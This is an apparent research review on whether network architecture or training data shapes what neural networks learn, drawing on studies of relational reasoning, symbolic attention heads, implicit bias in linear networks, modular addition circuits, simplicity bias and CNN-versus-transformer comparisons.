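Hamrick, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive bias for physical construction in humans and machines*, compared people and networks on the same task. A player sees an unstable tower of 2 to 10 blocks and can glue touching blocks together before gravity acts on it. The player loses one point for each use of glue, gains one for each block that stays in place, and gains 10 more for keeping the whole tower standing with the least possible glue.

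The human participants were volunteers from DeepMind, 25 of whom finished. Each of the 25 played 9 practice towers and then 135 more, which were worth at most 1,977 points in total. They averaged 900 points, and the best scored 1,154. Ten said they worked from top to bottom.

Hamrick and colleagues tested four agents on the same task:

- The fully connected agent received the position and orientation of every block in one long list. It needed a separate network for each size of tower.
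- The all-pairs graph agent received the same information and had the same choice of actions, but processed the blocks as nodes, with an edge between every pair.
- The contact graph agent had edges only between blocks that touched.
- The simulation agent did not learn. It ran a physics program to see how many blocks would fall after each possible use of glue, and picked the best.

The all-pairs graph agent beat the fully connected agent by about 884 points, and the human average fell between the two. The contact graph agent scored about 183 points more than the all-pairs agent, and the simulation agent scored about 156 more than the contact graph agent. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that knowing about relations may matter more than knowing physics in this task. The best support for this is the comparison between the fully connected and all-pairs agents, because they had the same inputs.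 The contact graph agent's input also included which blocks touched, so some of its lead came from extra information.

The graph agents could also handle some tower sizes they had not seen in training. When Hamrick and colleagues left out all towers of 7 and 10 blocks during training, the contact graph agent did about as well on them as an agent trained on every size. The all-pairs agent handled 7 blocks but did much worse on 10, which was more than in any tower it had trained on. A single fully connected network trained on all sizes averaged only 78 points.

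The graph agents learned far more slowly than people do. Each agent trained for 300,000 episodes, while the people had nine practice towers and a lifetime of experience handling objects. That prior experience makes the comparison uneven, an objection Lake and colleagues also faced when they compared human and machine learning on the video game Frostbite.

The experiment also shows how easily someone could mistake a lack of ability for a preference. The fully connected agent made only 417 attempts to glue something, while the all-pairs agent made 1,345. The fully connected agent may have learned that glue rarely helped it, since 46% of its attempts were on pairs of blocks that it could not glue, but an observer might conclude that it disliked spending points. People erred in the opposite direction, using glue where none was needed in 73% of their errors, compared with 41% for the contact graph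 agent. This might be caution, but Hamrick and colleagues suggest that people tend to overestimate how unstable a tower is because they cannot see exactly where the blocks are.

### Same or different

A network can pass the tests above by knowing a lot about the particular objects. Psychologists use a stricter test in which only the relation between the objects matters. In the pattern ABA, the third item is the same as the first, and in ABB it is the same as the second. "Dog, cat, dog" and "plane, car, plane" both follow ABA. According to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), seven-month-old infants can already generalize such patterns to new items.

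*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) reviews several architectures that have to reason by comparing objects. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that passes only relations from the part of a network that perceives objects to the part that reasons about them. For example, if the first and third pictures in a series both show dogs, the reasoning part receives only the information that they match.

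The usual way to build one is with inner products. The perceiving part turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the inner product of two lists is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. If a dog is (1, 0) and a cat is (0, 1), then dog with dog gives 1 and dog with cat gives 0. Suppose a plane is (0.6, 0.8) and a car is (0.8, −0.6). Plane with plane gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and plane with car gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The reasoning part receives the same numbers in both cases, so a rule learned from dogs and cats works immediately for planes and cars.

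One of these designs, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, can learn such patterns from as few as four examples. Young children typically need fewer than about twenty, and standard networks need thousands. One experiment compared it with other networks, including a transformer and a relation network, using 100 objects. When the networks were trained on all 100, most of the others did well too. When they were trained on only five and tested on the other 95, only the Emergent Symbol Binding Network generalised well.

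Webb and colleagues attribute the relation network's failure to its function g, an ordinary network that receives both objects in full. It can learn to compare them, but it can also learn something about the particular objects in the training set that happens to give the right answers. With an inner product, the reasoning part can't take this shortcut. The two architectures had the same data and both fitted it, but they differed on new cases. Under the architecture claim, such differences should be small. The networks were small, though, and the task was narrow.

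A bottleneck also discards information that may be useful. Human reasoning depends partly on the content of a problem, and Webb and colleagues suggest that a version that let some of this content through might model people better.

More recent results are also mixed. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a small network whose wiring compares only matching features of two objects. Its accuracy fell little when the experimenters trained it on very few objects. But on unseen shapes its accuracy fell as much as that of the transformers in the comparison, and from a lower starting level.

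### The transformer as a graph network

Battaglia and colleagues pointed out that attention fits their framework. In a transformer each word of a sentence can count as a node, with an edge to every other word. Leaving out some details, one attention step computes

vᵢ′ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ b(vⱼ) / Σⱼ aᵢⱼ,

where aᵢⱼ is a positive number that depends on words i and j together, and b(vⱼ) is what word j contributes. This is a round of message passing on a graph in which everything is connected to everything else. The order of the words would make no difference if language models did not add a code for each word's position.

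Battaglia and colleagues note that a graph network also resembles a convolutional network if its nodes are points in space and only nearby ones interact. Chan's example of a large transformer and a large convolutional network is therefore partly a comparison between connecting all the nodes to each other and connecting only nearby ones.

The choice of edges can still affect how a network with a relational bias generalises. *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (2026) tested two such networks on questions that require following two links in a database of facts. One was a transformer whose attention could only follow links in the database. The other was a graph network with separate weights for each type of link. When the experimenters left two types of link out of training, the graph network's performance fell by 29.2 percentage points, four times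 as much as the transformer's.

An ordinary transformer has no relational bottleneck by the standard of Webb and colleagues. The weights aᵢⱼ depend on a comparison, but b(vⱼ) also passes on the content of word j. If abstract rules required a bottleneck, language models should be bad at them.

### Symbols that nobody built in

They are not bad at ABA and ABB, at least. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B, an open language model, two examples of a pattern made of random words and then the first two words of a third example. It supplied the right last word 95% of the time. They traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, which are the small attention units that work side by side in each layer:

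1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, replace each word with a code for its role, A or B.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work out which role should come next.
3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that has that role in the unfinished example.

Yang and colleagues got their main evidence by copying the output of particular heads from a prompt that followed one rule into a prompt that followed the other. For example, "dog cup dog" and "cup dog dog" both end in "dog", but the last word has role A in the first and role B in the second. The copying shifted the model's prediction towards the answer for the other rule. Since the word was the same in both prompts, the heads must have been carrying its role. Switching off the heads with the largest effects soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The heads represented the role in only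 a roughly abstract way, because their output kept some trace of the particular word.

This is evidence against the idea that a network needs a special architecture to handle symbols. A transformer's standard architecture may still have helped, and Yang and colleagues named two possible reasons: attention uses inner products, and it keeps the information used to compare words separate from the information each word contributes.

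*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) tested this by training small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB. Taylor Webb was also the first author of the relational bottleneck proposal, so he had no obvious reason to want architecture to be unimportant. Li and Webb again used a swap, replacing the internal code for one role with the code for the other. Their main measure, the flip rate, was how often the network then changed its answer to fit the other rule.

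They then removed the features that might have helped. A transformer with separate weights at each position (outside the attention units) had a flip rate of 100%, the same as the ordinary one. So did a transformer that used the same numbers for comparing words and for passing on their content. One with a small learned network in place of the inner product averaged about 90%. They also trained a fully connected network with no attention, and its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. It took about 40,000 training steps to reach top accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

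The variety of the data made a much larger difference. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules, the transformer's flip rate was 5% when it first reached high accuracy. It was 95% with ten rules, and close to 100% with two rules and at least 500 words. The networks trained on few words relied at first on statistics about individual words, although much longer training led them to the symbolic solution.

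Li and Webb also ran what is in effect a cue-conflict test. In training, some words appeared only in role A and others only in role B, so a network could solve the task either by remembering each word's usual role or by comparing the words. At test time, they swapped the two groups, so that a word's usual role pointed to the wrong answer. When every word had a fixed role and the vocabulary was 100 words, both the transformer and the fully connected network failed. With 10,000 words, both compared the words. Vocabulary size therefore determined which rule the networks learned, despite their very different architectures.

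Of the results on relations, this one supports the architecture claim most directly, but it has some weaknesses. The prompts were only five words long, and the small transformers reproduced just the first of the three groups of heads from Llama. Nobody yet knows how the fully connected network carries out the comparison. The modified transformers also trained on five million prompts with the largest vocabulary, where differences on this task are hard to detect.

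Differences do appear when data is scarce. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* describes a model entered in the 2026 BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on limited text. Some of its attention units keep relations separate from content. The model beat matched standard transformers on a test of grammar, with the largest gains on sentence structure, such as subject-verb agreement. The paper calls architecture the dominant factor in this kind of generalisation, nearly the opposite of Li and Webb's conclusion.

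The two findings are compatible if architecture matters most when the data is too limited to rule out shortcuts. That would also explain how the Emergent Symbol Binding Network could learn from four examples what a fully connected network learned from millions. Even then, a network may learn both rules. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports that models trained on pictures and text contain one circuit that matches objects and another that matches relations, and that the answer depends on which has more influence during prediction.

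Chan's version of the architecture claim requires the networks to be large and the data to be the same, but it doesn't require the data to be varied. The work on relations suggests that it should. Two architectures are more likely to learn the same rule when the data includes cases where other rules give wrong answers. Similarly, if two possible goals seldom conflict during training, different architectures may learn different values.

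## Small networks whose learned rule can be worked out

Training data determine a network's answers only on the examples they contain. Its answers on other inputs depend on its inductive bias. Suppose a network must learn to answer yes or no to four questions, but its training covers only three of them. Two rules fit the training data perfectly, and they differ only in their answer to the fourth question.

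The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, generalises this example. Averaged over every possible rule for assigning answers to questions, with each rule weighted equally, any two learning methods make the same number of errors on questions outside the training data. In the example, a method is right about the fourth question for half of the rules whether it guesses yes or no. Real tasks are not a random draw from all possible rules, so some methods work better than others in practice. A network that does well on new questions must have a bias that suits the task, but the theorem does not show how much of that bias comes from the architecture.

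Researchers can write out the rule that some very small networks have learned and see what it does on new inputs, which is rarely possible for large networks.

### One training example, three architectures

Each unit in a linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Ordinary networks also apply a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A linear network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has. With two inputs, the output is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, so the coefficients β₁ and β₂ fully describe the learned rule.

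*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares two designs of this kind, one dense (fully connected) and one convolutional. In the convolutional design, each filter is as wide as the input and wraps around at the end, and the last layer is fully connected. Both designs can produce any set of coefficients, so they can represent the same rules.

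The task is to sort points into positive and negative ones, using the sign of the output. The training error for a point with label y (1 or −1) and score s is e^(−ys). Once a rule sorts every point correctly, doubling its coefficients reduces the error further, so the coefficients keep growing and never settle. Their proportions can settle, though, and the proportions determine how the network sorts new points. Gunasekar and colleagues proved where those proportions end up under gradient descent, the usual method of changing the weights in small steps that reduce the error:

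- A dense network of any depth tends towards the direction of the β with the smallest ordinary norm, √(β₁² + β₂² + …), among all those that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero.
- A two-layer convolutional network tends towards the β with the smallest sum of Fourier magnitudes, under the same condition.

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and the magnitudes of its output are the strengths of those waves. A list of two numbers, β₁ and β₂, gives only two waves, a constant one of strength |β₁ + β₂|/√2 and an alternating one of strength |β₁ − β₂|/√2.

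The difference between the designs comes from how large the weights must be to produce each rule. Under the theorem's assumptions, gradient descent tends towards weights with a small sum of squares. If a network has to make the number 9 by multiplying two weights, using 3 and 3 gives a sum of 9 + 9 = 18, while using 1 and 9 gives 82. In general, the smallest possible sum for a number c is 2|c|. In the two-layer convolutional network, each wave is a product of one number from each layer, so the smallest sum for a rule is twice the sum of its wave strengths. A dense network can route all its coefficients through one hidden unit, where they share that unit's outgoing weight, and this reduces the smallest sum to twice the ordinary norm of the coefficients.

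Now train both networks on a single point, (2, 1), with a positive label. The rule must satisfy 2β₁ + β₂ ≥ 1.

The shortest β that does this points in the same direction as the training point, so the dense network tends towards the direction of (2, 1)/5 = (0.4, 0.2). For the convolutional network, |β₁ + β₂| + |β₁ − β₂| equals twice the larger of |β₁| and |β₂|, so training makes the larger of these as small as possible. If neither is bigger than m, then 2β₁ + β₂ is at most 3m, so m must be at least 1/3, and m equals 1/3 only if both coefficients do. The convolutional network therefore tends towards the direction of (1/3, 1/3).

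Both rules give the training point a score of 1. On a new point, (−1, 1.5), the dense network's rule gives −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 and the convolutional network's gives −1/3 + 1/2 ≈ +0.17, so they put the point in different classes. The table also includes a diagonal network, in which each input has its own separate chain of weights.

| Two-layer design | What training keeps small | Direction learned from (2, 1) | Score on (−1, 1.5) |
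|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Ordinary norm | (0.4, 0.2) | −0.1 |
| Convolutional | Sum of Fourier magnitudes | (1/3, 1/3) | about +0.17 |
| Diagonal | Sum of absolute values | (0.5, 0) | −0.5 |

The new point works as a cue-conflict test because its two inputs have opposite signs, whereas both were positive in training. The dense network's prediction agrees with the input that was stronger in training. The convolutional network gives the two inputs equal weight, and the diagonal network gives the second input no weight.

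The example meets every condition in Chan's version of the architecture claim. The networks train on the same data in the same order, and they are large enough to express any rule of this type. They are also equally capable, which was the extra condition in the 2024 defence of shard theory. So the claim is false if it covers all networks and all data. However, the example depends on having extremely little data. If the training set had included a label for (−1, 1.5), both networks would have learned to sort it correctly.

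### What the theorem assumes

Gunasekar and colleagues' result covers almost all starting weights and almost all datasets whose two classes can be separated by a weighted sum. They assumed that training drives the error to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. For the convolutional network, they also assumed that the waves stop shifting position. They did not prove that real training runs meet these assumptions.

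Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, removed some of these assumptions. They gave a condition on the starting weights under which the error must go to zero. For two-layer networks with a single training point, which includes the example above, they needed no assumptions about convergence. They also claimed at first to have removed the assumption about gradients in the general case, but withdrew that claim after finding a mistake in it.

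They tested the mirror image of the example, training on the point (1, 2). The networks had to output exactly 1 for this point, so the coefficients could settle on definite values. The predicted coefficients were (0.2, 0.4) for the dense network, about (0.33, 0.33) for the convolutional one and (0, 0.5) for the diagonal one. Each design started from the same four randomly chosen rules, with starting weights at several scales. When the starting weights were very small, the networks ended up close to the predicted values whichever rule they started from. Larger starting weights made the result depend more on the starting rule, as Yun and colleagues had calculated.

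In their sorting experiment, however, the starting weights still greatly affected the final direction after two million steps, when the error was down to about 0.00001. According to the theorem, they should not affect it in this kind of task. Yun and colleagues explain that the theorem describes what happens as the error reaches zero, and even very long training stops short of that. A fair comparison therefore needs several seeds of each design, even for these networks.

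The details of a design matter as much as its type. Yun and colleagues showed that a two-layer convolutional network with a filter one input wide, trained on a single point, tends towards the same direction as a dense network. Adding layers to the convolutional network strengthens its tendency to use few waves. Adding layers to the dense network makes no difference when there is one output, but with several outputs, even going from one layer to two changes the bias.

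Convolutional networks for photographs have many narrow filters and nonlinear steps. Gunasekar and colleagues expected these networks to have a related bias, though not exactly the same one. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) likewise treats linear networks as a first step towards understanding nonlinear ones.

### Adding with waves

Chan's own reason for doubting the architecture claim came from nonlinear networks whose task is simple enough for researchers to work out what they learned. The task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 is 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Chan's networks used a prime number instead of 12. The examples below use 59, as most of the later studies do.

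Networks usually solve the task with waves, in roughly these steps:

1. The network gives every number a position on a circle. At frequency k, adding 1 to the number moves its position k/59 of the way round.
2. It combines the positions of a and b into information about the position of their sum.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59). The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less.

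A single frequency separates the answers poorly. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.994. The network therefore uses several frequencies and adds up the scores. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the right answer scores 3 and an answer that is wrong by one scores only about 0.69, because it is close to the right answer on one circle and far from it on the other two.

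Chan reported that a one-layer transformer learned to add using three to five main frequencies. A two-layer fully connected network with about as many weights used up to 50.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that the number of frequencies a perceptron learns depends on how many hidden layers it has and whether it has an embedding, a table that turns each number into a list of values adjusted during training. A perceptron with one hidden layer and no embedding, whose input has a separate on-off unit for each number, learns every available frequency, which means 29 frequencies for addition modulo 59. Adding either a second hidden layer or an embedding reduces this to a handful. Transformers have an embedding as standard. Chan did not describe his perceptron in detail, but if it had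 one hidden layer and no embedding, this result would predict its 50 frequencies. The finding suggests that the difference was not caused by attention, the feature that most obviously separates a transformer from a perceptron, but it does not show that architecture is unimportant, because an embedding is also part of the architecture.

A few frequencies are enough to add reliably. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, and

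m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm. Here n is the number that the network divides by. For n = 59, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.3, so four frequencies will do. For n = 5,900, eight will do. Using all the frequencies gives a wider margin between the right answer and the wrong ones, and that is the solution the simple perceptron finds. McCracken and colleagues do not know why an embedding or an extra layer makes training stop at so few.

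Chance affects the frequencies too. Chan showed that four transformers with the same data and settings but different seeds learned different sets of frequencies. Three of them had four main frequencies and one had three, while an earlier network of the same design had five. Every training step used the whole training set, so the order of the examples could not have caused the differences. The gap between five frequencies and 50 is much larger than this variation, so it is clearly an effect of the design, but which particular frequencies a transformer uses seems to be a matter of chance.

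None of this affected the answers, however. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, and a network that has fully learned the task gets them all right. Two such networks can't give different answers to any question, so modular addition can show that their mechanisms differ but not whether the difference would matter elsewhere. Chan's inference from mechanism to generalisation needs evidence from another task.

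### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also differ in how they combine the two positions, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods. In the clock method, the network adds the two angles and scores answers as above. This requires multiplication, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and attention gives a transformer a way to multiply.

In the pizza method, the network takes the point halfway between the two positions, which lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 both give 1. The midpoint of 7 and 6 lies near the edge, 0.97 of the way out from the centre. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the same line through the centre, but on the other side and 0.26 of the way out. All the pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on this line, and each other answer has its own line. The network finds the answer by working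 out which line the midpoint is on. The side of the centre doesn't matter, so taking absolute values is enough, and ordinary layers can easily do that.

The pizza method can't identify the sum of two directly opposite numbers, such as 10 and 4, from a single circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The method's scores are the clock method's scores multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/n)|, which is zero for opposite pairs and small for nearly opposite pairs. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

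Zhong and colleagues found the pizza method in a transformer whose attention they had fixed so that it was the same for every input, and the clock method in a standard one. They checked this in several ways:

- In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula for about 75%.
- When they removed everything except one circle from that network's embedding, it got 32.8% of the answers right and failed on pairs separated by particular distances. With three circles it got 91.4% right.
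- The standard network kept 100% accuracy with three circles.

The damaged networks make different mistakes, although the intact ones give identical answers. This lends some support to Chan's suspicion that a difference in mechanism can show up under unusual conditions.

Zhong and colleagues also varied how much of the learned attention a network could use, from none to all of it. Most networks used the pizza method at low settings and the clock method at high settings, with a sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change came at a higher setting. Zhong and colleagues think this is because extra width benefits the ordinary layers more than attention. The effect of architecture therefore depends on size, so making both networks "sufficiently large", as Chan's example requires, could itself change which method a transformer learns.

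Many networks did neither. By a strict test, only about a third of the one-layer transformers and about a tenth of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not determine how these work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, citing seven. The strict test probably explains part of the disagreement.

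### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and perceptrons all carry out the same abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result in number theory. Suppose a number below 91, which is 7 × 13, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the number to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so the two remainders together identify the number.

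A prime such as 59 has no exact groups of this kind, but waves create approximate ones. At frequency 3, the neighbours of 10 on the circle are 30 and 49, so a unit that responds most strongly to 10 responds almost as strongly to them. At frequency 17, the neighbours of 10 are 3 and 17. Each unit picks out a broad group of possible answers, and the right answer is where the groups from different frequencies overlap.

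To test this, McCracken and colleagues trained perceptrons and transformers with one to four layers under many settings. They then replaced the units' actual responses with the simple waves that the theory predicts. In most cases the networks remained just as accurate. When they used 66, which does have exact groups, every architecture tended to learn frequencies that match those groups. In the deeper networks, separate waves for a and b were enough to describe the later layers of perceptrons, but the later layers of transformers also contained waves for a + b.

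In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), most of the same team went further and concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one clock and one pizza, and looked at all the units with the same frequency together. Just after attention, both networks arranged the 3,481 questions in nearly the same flat disc, the shape that the pizza method predicts. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each network.

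The same analysis found a previously undescribed difference between architectures. If a perceptron adds the two numbers' embeddings before processing them, it also forms a disc. If it receives the embeddings side by side, it forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which needs four dimensions. Flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc, but loses some information about which two numbers went in.

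These networks give the same answers and follow the same general plan, but the number of frequencies and the shape of the intermediate steps vary with the design. Whether they have learned the same thing therefore depends on how closely one compares them. Their similarity just after attention does not by itself explain away the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in their outputs. The task probably constrains the general plan strongly, while the architecture affects how a network carries it out. However, networks are more likely to agree on a task where every question has one right answer, and questions about what to prefer often have no single right answer.

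### The preference for simple functions

When many functions fit the data, networks of very different designs usually learn a fairly simple one, such as a smooth curve through a set of points instead of one that swings wildly between them. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that networks also learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Deep linear networks and extremely wide networks both do this. Small language models first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and only later how to match nested brackets.

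Architectures that all prefer simple rules can still break ties differently, because what counts as simple can depend on the architecture. In the linear networks, each of the three designs learned the simplest rule by a different measure of simplicity. For example, (0.4, 0.2) is simpler than (1/3, 1/3) when measured by the ordinary norm, but (1/3, 1/3) is simpler when measured by Fourier magnitudes.

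One way to test whether the preference comes from the network or from its training is to remove gradient descent. In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues picked weights at random until the network fitted a small training set perfectly. Such networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained in the ordinary way, which suggests that most weight settings that fit the data correspond to reasonable rules. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues found that networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Drawing the weights from a wider range weakened this bias, so the initialisation also contributes to it.

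In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney and colleagues examined untrained networks with random weights and traced the bias toward simple functions to particular components. The common ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, favours simple functions, as do some other standard parts. Networks built with different units can favour complicated functions. Transformers have the same bias as simpler networks because they contain the same parts. On this account, today's architectures share this bias largely because engineers build them from similar components.

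The optimiser seems to play a part too. In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein compared trained networks with random ones that fit the same data, again using small training sets. Widening a network improved its performance on new examples only if it had been trained by gradient descent, so that benefit came from the optimiser. Adding depth hurt the performance of trained and random networks about equally, which points to the architecture. Neither the optimiser nor the architecture explains everything. Such experiments are practical only with very little data, because random networks almost never fit a large training set.

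Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a theory in which the preference can be strong enough to override accuracy. It applies to Bayesian learning, in which the learner gives each region of possible weights a probability based on the data. For n examples, a solution with average error ℓ has a cost of approximately

ℓn + λ ln n,

and the learner favours the solution with the lower cost. The number λ measures how complex the solution is. Imagine a simple solution with λ = 5 and a complex one with λ = 20 whose error is lower by 0.01. The complex one saves 0.01n in error and pays an extra 15 ln n for its complexity. With 10,000 examples it saves 100 and pays about 138, so the simple solution wins. With 20,000 examples it saves 200 and pays about 149, so the complex one wins. If the two fit the data equally well, the simple one wins however much data there is.

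This could matter for values, because Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the goal people intend may be complicated and that a simpler, dangerous goal may fit the training data almost as well. The theory does not yet show that real networks would learn the simpler goal, since gradient descent may not find the solution that is most probable under Bayesian learning. Architecture could also still affect the outcome, because the same rule can have a different λ in a different network.

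In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues used a training process to design new units to replace ReLU, and looked for tasks on which the new units did better. These included modular arithmetic and tasks in which ordinary networks rely on an easy cue that happens to match the right answer in training. Units that favour more complex functions worked better on these tasks. Changing one small component, without changing the data, can therefore affect whether a network relies on the easy cue.

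## Convolutional networks and transformers trained on the same images

Chan illustrates the architecture claim with a large convolutional network and a large transformer. Researchers have compared these two designs most often on image classification, in which a network receives a photograph and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. The standard dataset is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy on ImageNet usually means the percentage of new photographs for which the network's most probable label is correct.

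These studies are only indirect evidence about values, but some come close to the conditions in Chan's example because their networks are large and have similar training data and accuracy.

### How much data a vision transformer needs

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer on photographs, leaving its design almost unchanged from the version used for language. They cut each picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, which the network processes like the words of a sentence. A picture 224 pixels square gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch has a code for its position, but at the start of training these codes contain no information about which patches are neighbours, whereas a convolutional network has that information built in.

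When ImageNet was the only training data, the vision transformers scored a few percentage points below similarly sized ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues then trained both designs on random samples of JFT, a private Google collection of labelled pictures. With 9 million pictures, a small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used a similar amount of computation, but with 90 million or more it did better. On all 303 million, their largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, while a large ResNet reached 87.54% after about four times as much computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

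After training, the transformer had similar position codes for neighbouring patches and for patches in the same row or column. Some attention heads in the earliest layers drew mainly on nearby patches, while others drew on most of the picture. The transformer had therefore learned from data part of what engineers build into a convolutional network. Enough data might also remove differences in how the two designs break ties, but a higher accuracy score cannot show whether it does.

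### Equal accuracy for equal computation

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, an updated convolutional network. After training on a larger version of ImageNet, ConvNeXts did at least as well as similarly sized Swin transformers, a type of vision transformer. This result challenged many researchers' belief that transformers gain more from large datasets than convolutional networks do.

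Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) made the comparison at a much larger scale in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They trained NFNets, another family of convolutional networks, on a version of JFT with about 4 billion images, and then briefly on ImageNet. They also estimated how long the best published transformers would take to train on the same type of chip.

| Network | Design | Training cost (core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
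|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The comparison is not exact, because the transformers had trained on an earlier version of JFT with about 3 billion pictures and the design of the NFNets suits this type of chip especially well. Even so, these problems are unlikely to hide a large difference. Smith and colleagues concluded that computation and data matter most for the performance of any sensibly designed network. James Betker, an engineer at OpenAI, has made a similar but broader claim about generative models.

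More recent work often combines the two designs. *DINOv3* (2025) describes training ConvNeXts to reproduce the outputs of a much larger vision transformer, with about 7 billion weights, instead of learning from human labels. These ConvNeXts handled unusual pictures much better than the original ones. *ConvCue* (2026) reports that adding convolutional features to three transformer-based models for pictures and text raised their average scores on 13 tests by about 3, 5 and 10 points. Matched models that had the same extra training without the convolutional features did worse. Convolution may therefore supply something useful that large transformers haven't fully learned from their data.

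### Which pictures networks learn first

Two networks with 90% accuracy could be wrong about completely different pictures. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) tested whether networks learn the same pictures at the same stage of training. After each pass through the data, they recorded what share of the networks with a given architecture classified each picture correctly. A picture's score was the average of these shares, so a picture with shares of 0, 0.5 and 1 over three passes would score 0.5. A high score means that the networks learned the picture early.

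On ImageNet, the scores from two groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another convolutional network, was 0.97. It was still 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network that made nearly twice as many errors. ResNet-50 first learned the pictures that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

Not every method learns the pictures in this order. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned another collection in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, or used some artificial data, even networks with the same architecture learned the examples in different orders from one another. The agreement therefore depends on regularities in real photographs that neural networks pick up in a similar way.

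The result is limited evidence for Chan's example because all the image networks were convolutional. The networks also agreed less on pictures unlike their training data, which matters because values show in unfamiliar situations. A group of 27 ResNet-50s agreed most on new ImageNet photographs and less on other kinds of pictures, though always more than they would by chance.

### Different architectures, different paths

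Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared a vision transformer with convolutional and fully connected networks in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained 2,296 networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. They varied the architecture, size, optimiser and several other settings, used ten random seeds, and saved each network at about 70 points during training.

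To compare two saved networks, they calculated the distance

d = −(1/N) Σₙ ln Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c)),

where N is the number of pictures, and pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) are the probabilities that the two networks give to label c for picture n. Suppose one network gives a picture a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, while the other gives each label 50%. The inner sum is √0.45 + √0.05 ≈ 0.89, and the distance is −ln 0.89 ≈ 0.11. If both networks give the same probabilities, the distance is 0.

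The networks saved during a training run form a path from uninformed predictions towards correct ones. These paths could have spread through a space of 450,000 dimensions, but three dimensions captured 76% of the pattern of distances between the networks. In this sense, all the architectures learned in a broadly similar way.

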